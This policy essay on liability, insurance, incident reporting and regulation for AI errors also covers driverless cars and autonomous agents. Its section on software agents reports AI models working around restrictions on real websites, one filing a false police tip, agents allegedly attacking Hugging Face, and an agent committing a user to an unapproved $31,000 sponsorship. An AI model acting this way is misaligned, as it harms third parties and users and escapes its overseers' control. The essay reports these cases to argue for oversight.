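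Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, propose compulsory or voluntary insurance for AI legal advice. Providers would pay premiums based on how well their systems perform, and users would receive compensation through a simple process with terms set in advance. They argue that lawsuits are a poor remedy for these users because many providers are small start-ups that disclaim liability, and because people who used AI because they had no lawyer are unlikely to be able to sue over its advice. The cost could be modest. If one user in 1,000 loses $2,000 because of bad advice, cover costs $2 a user plus overheads, which a $10 service could include in its price.

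Claims alone would be a poor basis for setting premiums. A veteran told he had 30 days to appeal instead of 60 may give up and never learn of the mistake, so the provider that misled him would look reliable. The insurer would also have to test the AI's advice.

Compulsory insurance also gives insurers a veto, because the requirement becomes a ban on any use that none of them will cover at a reasonable price. A general mandate for AI is therefore risky while insurers are adding exclusions. It would be safer to mandate insurance only for uses such as consumer legal advice, with a modest minimum limit, especially if the legislature first confirmed that several insurers would offer the cover.

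*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends requiring the few developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance, but only for catastrophes. The proposal would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, because joint ownership would give each developer a reason to monitor the others' safety. It would bar them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries, known as captives, because these provide no outside check.

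### A state backstop

Nuclear power is the usual model for losses too large for private insurers. Under America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion. Compensation beyond that is left to the federal government. CSIS proposes a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes, introduced in stages as better data on losses becomes available.

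In the example of the 1,000 firms, insurers might pay the first $50 million, a fund financed by developers the next $250 million and the state the remaining $700 million. Insurers would no longer need $1 billion, so premiums would fall. The state would pay an average of $7 million a year. Free cover would give developers less reason to prevent the failure, so the state should charge them at least $7 million a year in total, with lower charges for those that pass independent tests. Trout and colleagues warn that the American backstop for terrorism insurance, introduced in 2002, works as a subsidy and has probably created moral hazard.

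A state backstop can change behaviour even if it is never used, because developers and insurers can take larger risks once they know the state will pay for the worst outcome. CSIS overlooks this effect when it argues that a backstop would go unused, and so cost nothing, if private insurers can manage without it.

Insurers can sometimes price rare disasters with very little data. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. A later study found that they had the right order of magnitude, while a government report's estimate of once in 20,000 reactor-years was far too low. But their engineers could inspect a small number of plants in known places, whereas an AI failure could spread through thousands of businesses, and the law would have to define which losses counted as part of it. A vague definition could lead to expensive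 disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

A backstop is worth preparing for a failure that could bankrupt many insurers at once, but it would do little about everyday errors such as wrong pressure settings at one firm.

### Performance guarantees

With a performance guarantee, the insurer pays when a tool's measured error rate exceeds an agreed level, even if no victim sues or makes a claim. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018, and its experts assess the model first.

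Suppose an insurer guarantees the example firm an error rate of 2%. Each month, an independent checker examines 2,000 random answers for $6,000. If more than 60 (3%) are wrong, the insurer pays $40,000 for every percentage point above 2%. Assuming the checker notices every error, a chatbot that stays at 2% would trigger a payment by chance about one month in 1,000. If an update raised the rate to 4%, the insurer would pay about 99% of the time, and the average payment would be close to $80,000, the cost of the 200 extra errors.

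The checker has to be independent, because a firm that ran its own test would be paid for failing it. The insurer also needs to count refusals and fix the mix of questions in advance, since the error rate can change when customers start asking harder ones. A guarantee does not solve the correlation problem. If the insurer had guaranteed all 50 firms and the same update reached every one, the insurer would owe about $4 million that month.

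For a narrow use with a measurable error rate, this kind of guarantee is the most promising form of AI insurance, because the insurer must measure errors before it can set a price. Its main weakness is that the money goes to the firm, so a customer harmed by an error gets nothing unless the firm has also promised refunds. A regulator that accepts a guarantee as proof of insurance should therefore require that promise too.

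## Reporting errors and investigating them

Performance guarantees, like most other mechanisms from negligence law to certification, work only if somebody counts the errors. Random samples are enough to count common errors but usually miss rare ones.

Suppose the model behind the example firm's chatbot gives a dangerous answer about gas valves once in 50,000 answers. A firm that checks 2,000 answers a month has about a 4% chance of finding one in any given month. Together, the 50 firms that use the model send 500,000 answers a month, about ten of which contain this error. If customers report a fifth of them, each firm hears of one about every two years, but anyone who received all the reports would see about 24 a year.

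The design of a reporting system affects how many reports arrive and what anyone can do with them.

| Choice | Reason for the first option | Reason for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory or voluntary | Reaches firms that would rather hide an error | Brings in near misses that no legal definition would cover |
| Named or confidential | Customers and regulators can act against a particular firm | People admit more when it costs them less |
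| Sent to a regulator or a neutral body | A regulator can order a fix | A body that cannot punish anyone receives franker reports |
| Usable in court or not | Victims get evidence they could not otherwise obtain | Firms have less reason to leave things out |
| Investigated by the firm or an outsider | The firm knows its own system | An outsider has less reason to clear the firm |

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

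The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over running it. NASA removes names from each report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and returns a dated slip to the pilot as proof of filing. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the slip protects the pilot from a fine or suspension, though the finding stays on record. The pilot must have filed within ten days and have no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

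A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes but cannot punish anyone. Airlines and manufacturers lend it their engineers, but it bars their lawyers and insurers from taking part. By law, nobody can use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual findings. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove fault themselves.

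The evidence that this system improves safety is suggestive. The FAA says that a joint programme with airlines, which drew on accident investigations and other safety data, helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But aircraft and cockpit warning systems also improved over those years, and there was no comparison group. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) offers a better test, using differences between airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses that had looked dangerous. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of danger. AI users may also fail to learn from such near misses, because a lawyer who catches an invented citation before filing can delete it and tell nobody.

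### Medical devices

American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and publishes them in a database called MAUDE, but warns that nobody can calculate how often a device fails from these reports alone. The reason is that

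number of reports = number of uses × error rate × share of errors reported

MAUDE gives only the number of reports. If reports about a device double, the device may have become less safe, more widely used or better known for a fault.

The share of errors reported can be tiny. GAO found in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their device problems to the FDA, and in 1990 Congress required hospitals to report some of them. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing reporting system is inadequate for assessing their safety. The reports can still help detect problems, since even one detailed report can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

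### The Post Office Horizon scandal

The British Post Office treated people who reported software errors as suspects. In 1999, large numbers of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices, began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If a branch had less, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

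Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In one fault, a screen would not close, and a sub-postmaster who pressed Enter repeatedly recorded an £8,000 transfer four times. This left her branch £24,000 short on paper. Sub-postmasters who called the helpline about shortfalls were often told that nobody else had the problem. Many paid from their savings. Others signed false accounts so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting or theft. It brought most of the cases itself, so it investigated and prosecuted losses that it claimed to have suffered.

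Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's faults. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a note warning that a fault had affected about 60 branches and could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. The Post Office did not disclose the note. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

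In 2013 the Post Office began holding a weekly call to collect reports of Horizon problems in one place, as its lawyers had advised. One of those lawyers, Simon Clarke, soon warned it in writing about its duty to keep records, because he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes. The Post Office knew that a list of faults could help the people it had prosecuted. A firm that collects reports of its chatbot's errors may also be tempted to destroy them, so an outside body should hold a copy.

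Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to figures cited by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The average rose from about 8 a year to more than 50, and most of the earlier 90 convictions came after the Horizon software was first used in 1996. Anyone who had compared convictions before and after the software arrived would have had reason to investigate it.

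In a 2019 case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, but appeals were slow and many victims did not want to return to court. Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without an appeal, and Scotland passed its own Act. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

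### The presumption that computers work

The law made it harder for the sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office lobbied against this rule, and in 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews English law, recommended repealing it. After the repeal, criminal courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

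The old rule might not have prevented the convictions. Britain's highest court had decided in 1993 that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could vouch for them, and Fujitsu employees did vouch for Horizon. A stronger protection would be to make the prosecution disclose the system's fault records whenever a defendant disputes its output.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, acknowledged that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under the amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. They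 would have admitted other computer evidence only if satisfied that it was reliable.

The government had objected to an earlier proposal because almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's record of Baroness Kidron's speeches on the bill. The amendment largely answers that objection, since few defendants would dispute the time on a text message. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said in the debate that France and Germany are stricter and that their criminal courts still function. Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without access to it. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated she would rather change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases.

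Those rules may be able to require notice and disclosure but not to abolish the presumption, because it is part of the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee that writes the rules agreed that it cannot decide when expert evidence is admissible, for the same reason. The committee discussed computer evidence in May, but its latest amendments, in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect in October and did not change the rules on that subject. As far as the public record shows, the presumption still applied in early December 2026.

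The Post Office has opposed an appeal over Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. In June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts face a similar problem with AI evidence. An expert witness who relies on software must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method that was reliably applied. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that this rule doesn't clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to machine output that a party offers without an expert.

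Some public commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward and redrafted it to cover only AI. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

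A higher committee also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away at the earliest. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

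Even the new draft would probably not have helped Misra. It defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a branch's cash balance is none of these. A rule requiring disclosure of known faults in any disputed software would protect more defendants without needing a definition of AI.

### What AI companies must report

Several laws now require reports of AI incidents, but they mostly concern severe harm or the most powerful models.

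| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread incidents |
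| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents, such as injuries caused by losing control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois law, signed July 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

None of these laws would ordinarily require a report about the wrong pressure setting, an invented citation in a lawyer's brief or a wrong appeal deadline. The EU treats a research tool for judges as high-risk but not one for lawyers, and an error in a judge's tool would have to be reported only if it caused one of the listed harms. Crashes of driverless cars have their own reporting rules, but most everyday AI errors are never reported to a public authority.

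SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Schwarcz and Wolff support the law's emphasis on reporting over liability because insurers spent two decades trying to price cyber risks without good data. They are right that insurers need data, but the law's reporting duty is too narrow to produce much of it. An insurer pricing cover for the example firm needs to know how often chatbots mislead customers, which SB 53's reports will not show.

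### A federal incident database

CSIS proposes a broader database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards. Companies would report routine errors voluntarily, and NIST would publish the reports without names, as NASA does with reports from pilots. Reporting severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be mandatory, which would probably require a new statute. The statute could also keep reports out of lawsuits and exempt them from freedom of information requests. CSIS argues that AI errors are safer to share than security flaws because knowing that a system invented a medical code gives attackers little help.

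The paper says the voluntary part needs no legislation, yet it promises companies a safe harbour from penalties, which NIST cannot provide alone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works because the FAA, which can punish pilots, agreed not to punish those who report. No single American agency has that power over AI companies, and their main fear may be private lawsuits, which an agency's promise would not stop. NIST could start by removing names from reports and keeping no record of who filed them. Congress could later bar the use of reports as evidence but still let victims obtain the underlying logs, much as it did for accident investigations.

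A firm may never learn that its chatbot was wrong, whereas a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude usually finds out within minutes. A voluntary database will therefore contain mainly errors that customers noticed. To correct for this, NIST could ask some firms to also check random samples of their chatbots' answers, then compare the estimated total number of errors with the number reported. If customers report 20 of an estimated 200 errors a month, the reporting rate is 10%.

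### A minimum error report

A useful report can fit on one page. The example firm could file this one about the outdated manual it found through its logs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Customer chatbot, with the exact model version and the date of its last change |
| Task | Telling customers the maximum pressure for a water heater |
| Error | Gave the old maximum after the manufacturer had lowered it |
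| Dates | 1 September to 30 November |
| Number of errors | 180 |
| Number of uses | 30,000 answers in total, 240 of which used the outdated page |
| How the firm found it | One customer complained, then the firm searched its logs |
| Known harm | One broken heater, $400 |
| Likely cause | The firm left the old manual in the system |
| What the firm did | Removed the manual and sent 180 corrections |
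| Who else may be affected | Any firm that still uses the old manual |

The number of uses lets readers compare error rates across reports. If a second firm reports 30 errors of the same kind in 1,000 answers, it has far fewer errors than the first firm, but its error rate is 3%, five times the first firm's 0.6%. The form should also ask how the firm found the errors. Only one of the 180 customers had complained, so a database built on complaints would have recorded only one error.

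## Applying the mechanisms to systems that act without review

A customer who gets a wrong answer from the example firm's chatbot can check the manual before she touches the valve. Suppose the firm connects the chatbot to its payment system so that it can send refunds by itself. A wrong refund leaves the firm's account before anyone reviews it, and the firm may never get the money back.

Checking every action would remove much of the benefit of automation, but a firm can check the expensive ones. Suppose a system sends 10,000 refunds a month, 9,500 of them for $40 and 500 for $1,000, and 2% of each kind are wrong. A $3 check that catches 80% of errors saves an average of $16 on a large refund but only 64 cents on a small one. An employee should therefore approve the large refunds, while software limits the small ones to, say, 50 an hour. If a fault starts at midnight, the firm can lose at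 most $16,000 on small refunds by 8 a.m.

Stock markets have long relied on such limits, because trading programs act too fast for anyone to approve each order. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost more than $460 million. An American rule already required brokers to automatically block orders above preset limits, and the regulator fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. The rule did not prevent the loss, but it shows that the law can define a duty of care without requiring anyone to read each output.

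Several firms' systems can also cause harm together that none would cause alone. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices, and regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Exchanges could cancel and pause trades because the trades passed through them. Software agents that deal with one another over the open internet have no such intermediary except the banks and card networks that carry their payments.

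Each mechanism needs some change before it can work without a reviewer.

| Mechanism | What it relies on when a person reviews outputs | What it needs when nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A user who could have caught the error | A company that owes compensation for wrong actions, even those it did not notice |
| Professional duty | Someone who reads the output and signs it | A named person who answers for the system's limits, its testing and the decision to keep it running |
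| Certification | A test of single answers | A test of whole tasks, including whether the system stops when it should |
| Disclosure | A reader who can check the answer | A contact who can stop the system or undo its action |
| Provenance | A link from each statement to its source | A log of each action and the permission behind it, and a mark that tells outsiders whose system acted |
| Insurance | Claims from customers | Cover for strangers whom the system harms, priced on its tests and limits |
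| Reporting | People who notice errors | Automatic reports of emergency stops, blocked actions and reversed payments |

### Required human oversight

Many legislators prefer to require human oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that they fail in two ways. First, people are bad at overseeing algorithms, because they trust advice too much whether it is good or bad, and often override the system when it is right. Second, the requirement can do harm by legitimising a flawed system, because an agency can cite the human overseer to justify adopting a tool it could not otherwise defend, and can blame that person when the tool fails.

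In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two to one, and federal investigators criticised how it supervised them. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but a company that asks one person to watch a car that nearly always drives correctly should expect lapses.

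Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply in *Humans in the Loop* that people can serve purposes other than catching errors, such as slowing a process down or giving those affected by a decision someone to talk to. They want the law to specify which purpose a human serves and to define the job accordingly.

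Both positions count against a rule that requires only a human presence, and both allow tested oversight. The example firm can plant false refund requests among the large ones and measure how many its employee stops. The approval step is a real safeguard if the employee stops 80% of them, but at 10% the firm should lower its limits instead of citing the employee as proof of care.

### Permits, notices and recalls for driverless cars

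Driverless taxis are the fullest test of these mechanisms, because they have carried passengers for years under close regulation. Under California's 2026 rules, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. A company that wants to charge fares needs a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (2026).

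The 50,000-mile requirement for light vehicles can expose frequent faults, but most human drivers would cover that distance without injuring anyone, so reports after deployment matter more. In 2021 the federal road-safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. California's new rules also cover system failures, hard braking and miles travelled, so the state can calculate rates per mile. The FDA cannot calculate rates from its reports on medical devices.

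Reports are useful only if companies tell the truth, and a reporting duty is much stronger when the regulator can stop the activity. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal investigators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and received a $500,000 criminal fine, but losing the permits cost it far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024.

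When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, police have no driver to ticket. Under the 2026 rules, officers can instead send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which puts the violation on record. The rules also give outsiders a way to intervene. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and if local officials close an area electronically, the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

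Recalls show both the danger and the advantage of running one program in every car. In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted its movement both times. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by mid-January, whereas many owners of ordinary cars take years to respond to a recall. But a company can only send out an update if it knows how to fix the fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo had no fix yet for one of the two recalls it announced that day.

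### The freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026, after its cars had driven onto sections closed for construction. It began restoring them in July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered another freeway section closed for active construction, near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company from all the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

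Waymo replied that neither the construction incidents nor the encounter with the patrol had caused an injury or collision, and it paused freeway rides in other states too. The regulator did not have to wait for an injury before acting, and it let Waymo keep operating on city streets. A regulator that can restrict where a company operates without revoking its permit is well suited to handling AI errors, because they often cluster in one kind of task. The example firm's chatbot could likewise lose permission to give pressure settings but keep answering questions about delivery.

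Earlier restrictions and corrective actions did not keep the cars from entering the closure in November, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To resume, Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The regulator would learn most from testing the cars on closures that it designs itself and does not describe to the company in advance, since a fix for one layout may fail on another.

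### The insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can limit what it pays an owner who altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety.

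This leaves the technical dispute to a company with experts, many similar claims and the money to wait. In the water heater case, the firm's insurer would pay the customer her $400 and then argue with the developer about whether the model or an outdated manual caused the error. But if recovery costs more than it brings in, the insurer will raise everyone's premiums instead, and a careless manufacturer will pay nothing. The British rule has almost no track record. The government has planned for the country's main licensing scheme for driverless cars to be fully operating in 2027.

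### How safe the cars are

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo produced this figure, chose the human benchmark and supplied the mileage, but outsiders can check its crash counts against reports to the federal regulator.

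An insurer's data support the same conclusion. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared liability claims over Waymo's first 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which worked on the study with Waymo, supplied the human claims. Waymo faced nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than expected. Claims are a good measure because people usually bring them only when they think the other side was responsible. However, two injury claims are a very small sample, and Waymo staff co-wrote the study.

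A more independent study, *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), found that automated cars were less likely than human drivers to crash in most situations but more likely to crash at dawn or dusk and while turning. It is less informative because it compared crashes with other crashes and did not account for the miles driven in each situation, so it cannot establish how often either kind of car crashes.

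The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The method is the same as for the 299 error-free answers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in 2025 in which a speeding human driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, so it will need many more miles to establish whether its death rate is above that average.

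The large fall in injury crashes is compatible with the freeway ban because most of the miles were on city streets, and injury figures exclude near misses, such as a car driving past construction workers without hitting anyone. A regulator needs the average injury crash rate to decide whether to allow driverless cars, and reports of near misses to decide where they can drive.

### Software agents

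Self-driving cars were a relatively easy case because crashes leave visible damage, miles are easy to count, and at a company like Waymo the developer, operator and insured party are largely the same. Software agents usually have none of these advantages.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, without anyone intending it to. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, so little harm followed, but nobody told the police for two months, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Unlike a driverless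 car crash, an action like this can go unnoticed by the people it affects until someone tells them.

Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The limit was sensible but came after the incidents, and Anthropic alone decided what to investigate and publish. Agents also have no unit like miles for calculating an incident rate. A rate per action would mean little, because one agent may take 500 small steps to book a trip while another may do serious damage in a single step. A rate per completed task, calculated separately for payments, messages and deleted files, would be more useful.

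The victim may have no connection to the agent. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. No court has ruled on these allegations. A duty to check outputs would not have helped Hugging Face, since no user was waiting for an output. The precautions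 that mattered were containing and monitoring the agents, which only OpenAI could do.

Agents that spend money are easier to control because payments leave records. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, and that Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a customer connects. *Acting with AI* describes a case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

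American law may not protect such a customer. Nearly every state has adopted a statute under which electronic agents can form binding contracts even if nobody reviewed the terms. Federal rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally not when the consumer gave someone else access to the account. It is unclear how that exception applies to software. A legislature could settle the matter by requiring a spending limit set by the customer and making the company that runs the agent bear any loss above it.

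Insurers may overestimate how well firms manage the risks of using agents. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### Treating the company as a principal

An employer usually has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer was careful. Several scholars would treat a company that deploys an AI agent similarly, as a principal liable for the agent's acts. This would give Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police a clear defendant without giving the software legal status.

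The principal is harder to identify. Heyneman set the goal, but another company built the agent and decided when it would ask for confirmation. *Acting with AI* distinguishes cases by how far the agent departed from the task. If the agent stayed within the plan the user had approved, it is treated much like a contractor, and responsibility depends on who controlled the work. If it changed its own aims without asking, the case resembles "frolic and detour", in which an employee departs from the job and the employer traditionally isn't liable. The paper would then turn to strict product liability so that the victim still has someone to sue.

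*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using the system's behaviour as evidence about the companies behind it. Courts would examine the goal the system pursued, the consequences it could predict and the safeguards it had, then map how each company's choices contributed to the harm. If the example firm had told its system to settle complaints as fast as possible and had set no refund limit, the firm would bear most of the responsibility. The method could suit a large case such as the one against OpenAI, but expert analysis of a causal map would cost far more than a $400 claim is worth.

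Mukherjee and Chang also cite a simpler rule from Roman law. A master who let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium* was liable for that trade only up to the fund's value, unless he had ordered the transaction himself. The analogy is limited because slaves were people and software is not, but the rule shows why a spending limit works. The other party can see how much the agent may commit and refuse to go further until a person confirms. Davos's organisers would have had a weak claim to a $31,000 sponsorship if the agent had carried a $1,000 limit that they could verify.

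### The reasonable-person test

Employers are normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, so treating a company as an AI system's principal still requires a standard for the system's conduct. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes a negligence standard for automated systems that are safer than people. The manufacturer would pay if a reasonable person would not have acted as the system did. As automation improves, the system would instead be compared with a reasonable computer.

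This avoids the expensive inquiry into a system's design. Driving into a marked construction closure is careless, so Waymo would have to compensate a worker hit by one of its cars there, even if its software is far safer than human drivers on average. Under an ordinary design-defect test, Waymo could cite the 82% figure in its defence.

The test is easy to apply to hallucinations, because a person would never invent a court case by accident. It works less well where machines and people have different abilities. A person might reasonably miss one sentence in a 1,000-page manual, while software can search all of it in a second. Courts applying a human standard would therefore excuse the software for an error it could easily have avoided. Courts applying a computer standard would not, but they would need evidence about what competing systems can do, which makes the inquiry expensive again.

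*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers instead. A developer should build an agent that checks whether an action fits the user's constraints, makes its uncertainty clear, confirms important steps, and keeps a log that investigators can use. The Davos agent would have failed this standard because it never asked Heyneman to approve the sponsorship. These duties are specific enough for engineers to follow, but they could become a formality. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, its user will soon approve without reading, and the developer will still have a log that shows consent. Confirmation should therefore be rare, and required only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

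### Paying without proof of fault

Compensation funds pay injured people without requiring proof of fault. The American vaccine injury programme, created in 1986, pays people from a tax on each dose. It publishes a table of injuries and time limits, and someone whose injury fits the table generally does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers similar funds for AI harms that cross borders, along with strict liability and the pooled arrangements used for nuclear accidents.

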